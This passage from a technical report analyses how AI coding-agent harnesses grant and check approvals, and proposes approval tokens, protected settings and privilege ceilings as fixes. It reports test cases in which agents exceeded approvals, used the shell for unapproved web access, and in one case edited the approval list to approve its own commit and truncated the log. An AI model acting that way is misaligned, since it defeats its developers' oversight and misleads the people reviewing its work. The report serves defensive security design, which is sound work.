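| The agent used the shell for web access, with only the web tool approved | 0 of 19 |

In the commit test, the user had approved one exact command. The repository contained a script that ran before every commit and added all changed files, including some unfinished notes. In ten of the other eleven runs, the agent tried to commit fewer files, and Claude Code blocked the command because it didn't match the approved one. Requiring an exact match therefore blocked the more careful commands and allowed the one with the unwanted effect.

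Wang set up each situation deliberately, so these figures show what Claude Code fails to detect but not how often users encounter it. They also depend on Wang's standard for what an approval covers. Many users would expect a permanent rule to apply in later sessions, and Wang's test of such a rule only simulated the earlier session.

Wang proposes an approval token, a protected record that ties each approval to a person, agent, session, tool, set of arguments, scope and expiry time. A replay of 118 recorded runs showed that the token would have blocked every case involving a subagent or a later session. It would not have blocked the test command that read an extra file, and it would have blocked only one of the nine commits. In the other eight, every detail in the token still matched, and only the command's effects differed.

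ZTAC's approvals close part of this gap. Each one applies to one request from one agent, expires after ten minutes, and is tied to the actual file. For a Git commit, it is also tied to the staged changes, so the agent can't add a file after the reviewer approves the commit. When Commey removed the ties to files and repository state, two more attacks succeeded. Commey doesn't claim the same guarantee for other Git operations, such as merging, because they depend on parts of the repository that the approval doesn't record.

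NVIDIA wants every action that crosses the sandbox's boundary to need a new approval, because "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control". Approval fatigue makes this practical only if the sandbox already allows routine work without approval.

### The agent can change its own limits

The limit on an agent's privileges is often stored in a settings file inside the project. An agent that can write to the workspace may therefore be able to change its own limit. The operating system treats this as an ordinary write to a permitted folder, and the next time the harness starts, it reads the file as if the developer had written it. NVIDIA adds that a malicious hook saved in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository.

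Harnesses usually respond by making these files read-only, even in a folder the agent may otherwise change. Claude Code and Codex both do this. The protection also has to cover files that don't exist yet. Vulners' *Improper Sandbox Protection* lists a flaw in which Claude Code's sandbox left a settings file unprotected if the file was missing at startup.

The records of past approvals need the same protection. When Commey ran ZTAC's broker without confining the agent, the agent could edit the list of approvals to approve its own commit, then shorten the log that would have shown it. Wang's prototype has a related weakness, because it keeps the secret key for its approval tokens in a file that the agent may be able to read. Zed saves permanent approvals in its settings file, so the agent shouldn't have access to that file.

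GitLab's agent platform reads a project's sandbox settings only from the default branch, the project's main version. An agent can propose a change on another branch, but the change has no effect until someone merges it through the normal review process. This is a sensible use of separation of privilege, provided that the agent can't merge its own work and the reviewer notices the change.

The settings may also determine whether the agent runs in a sandbox at all. If GitLab's sandbox can't start, the agent's job normally runs without it and prints a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead, and a project's settings can't override that choice. GitLab still can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own software image, because the image determines which program runs as the sandbox.

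Rules set by an administrator are the strongest protection, as long as they are stored where the agent can't change them. In Claude Code, for example, users can't allow anything that a centrally managed rule denies. A reviewing model can help with changes that the fixed rules don't cover. Under OpenAI's Auto-review policy, for instance, the reviewer should block "broad or persistent security weakening".

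### If a declaration can only narrow

If an agent's effective privilege is always limited to what both its ceiling and its declaration allow, inventing a need can't get it any privilege above the ceiling. A false claim about scope also fails if the service uses a verified identity to look up the ceiling. Understating risk is harmless only if the agent can't use a low risk rating to skip a check.

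The service must also honour a declaration that asks for less. OSV lists a since-fixed flaw in OpenClaw that gave write access to some requests that had declared only read access. Once a person or program can raise the privilege limit at the model's request, a made-up need becomes dangerous again because it can get the limit raised.

Grants left in place after the reason for them has passed do less damage under the rule. If the harness loses a command's declared limits, the command still can't exceed the ceiling. But a permanent approval raises the ceiling, and later declarations reduce the agent's access only if the agent chooses to narrow it.

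The rule doesn't help when a name leads to the wrong object, because people write ceilings in terms of names too. If the ceiling and the declaration both allow `config.txt`, so does their intersection, even if that name is a link to another file. The rule also doesn't prevent later execution outside the sandbox unless the agent gives up write access to the workspace, which few coding tasks allow. Protecting the settings has to come first, because if the agent can edit the ceiling, the model controls both sides of the intersection and the rule gives no protection.

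| Failure | Broken assumption | Countermeasure | If declarations can only narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misstates risk or need | The model's account is true | Judge the action, and let ratings only add checks | Disappears, unless a request can raise the ceiling or a rating can skip a check |
| Service accepts a claimed scope | Callers claim only what they may have | Grant only scopes approved for a verified identity | Disappears, if the service honours the rule |
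| Name leads to another object | A name always means the same object | Check the object, then use only that object | Remains |
| Privileged program acts on the agent's files | Effects end with the sandboxed process | Protect files that run automatically, confine the programs that run them, and review other changes | Remains |
| Grant outlasts its reason | The conditions of the approval still hold | Store the limits, agent, object and expiry with each approval | Shrinks |
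| Agent edits its own limits | Someone else controls the ceiling | Keep settings and approval records where the agent can't write | Remains |
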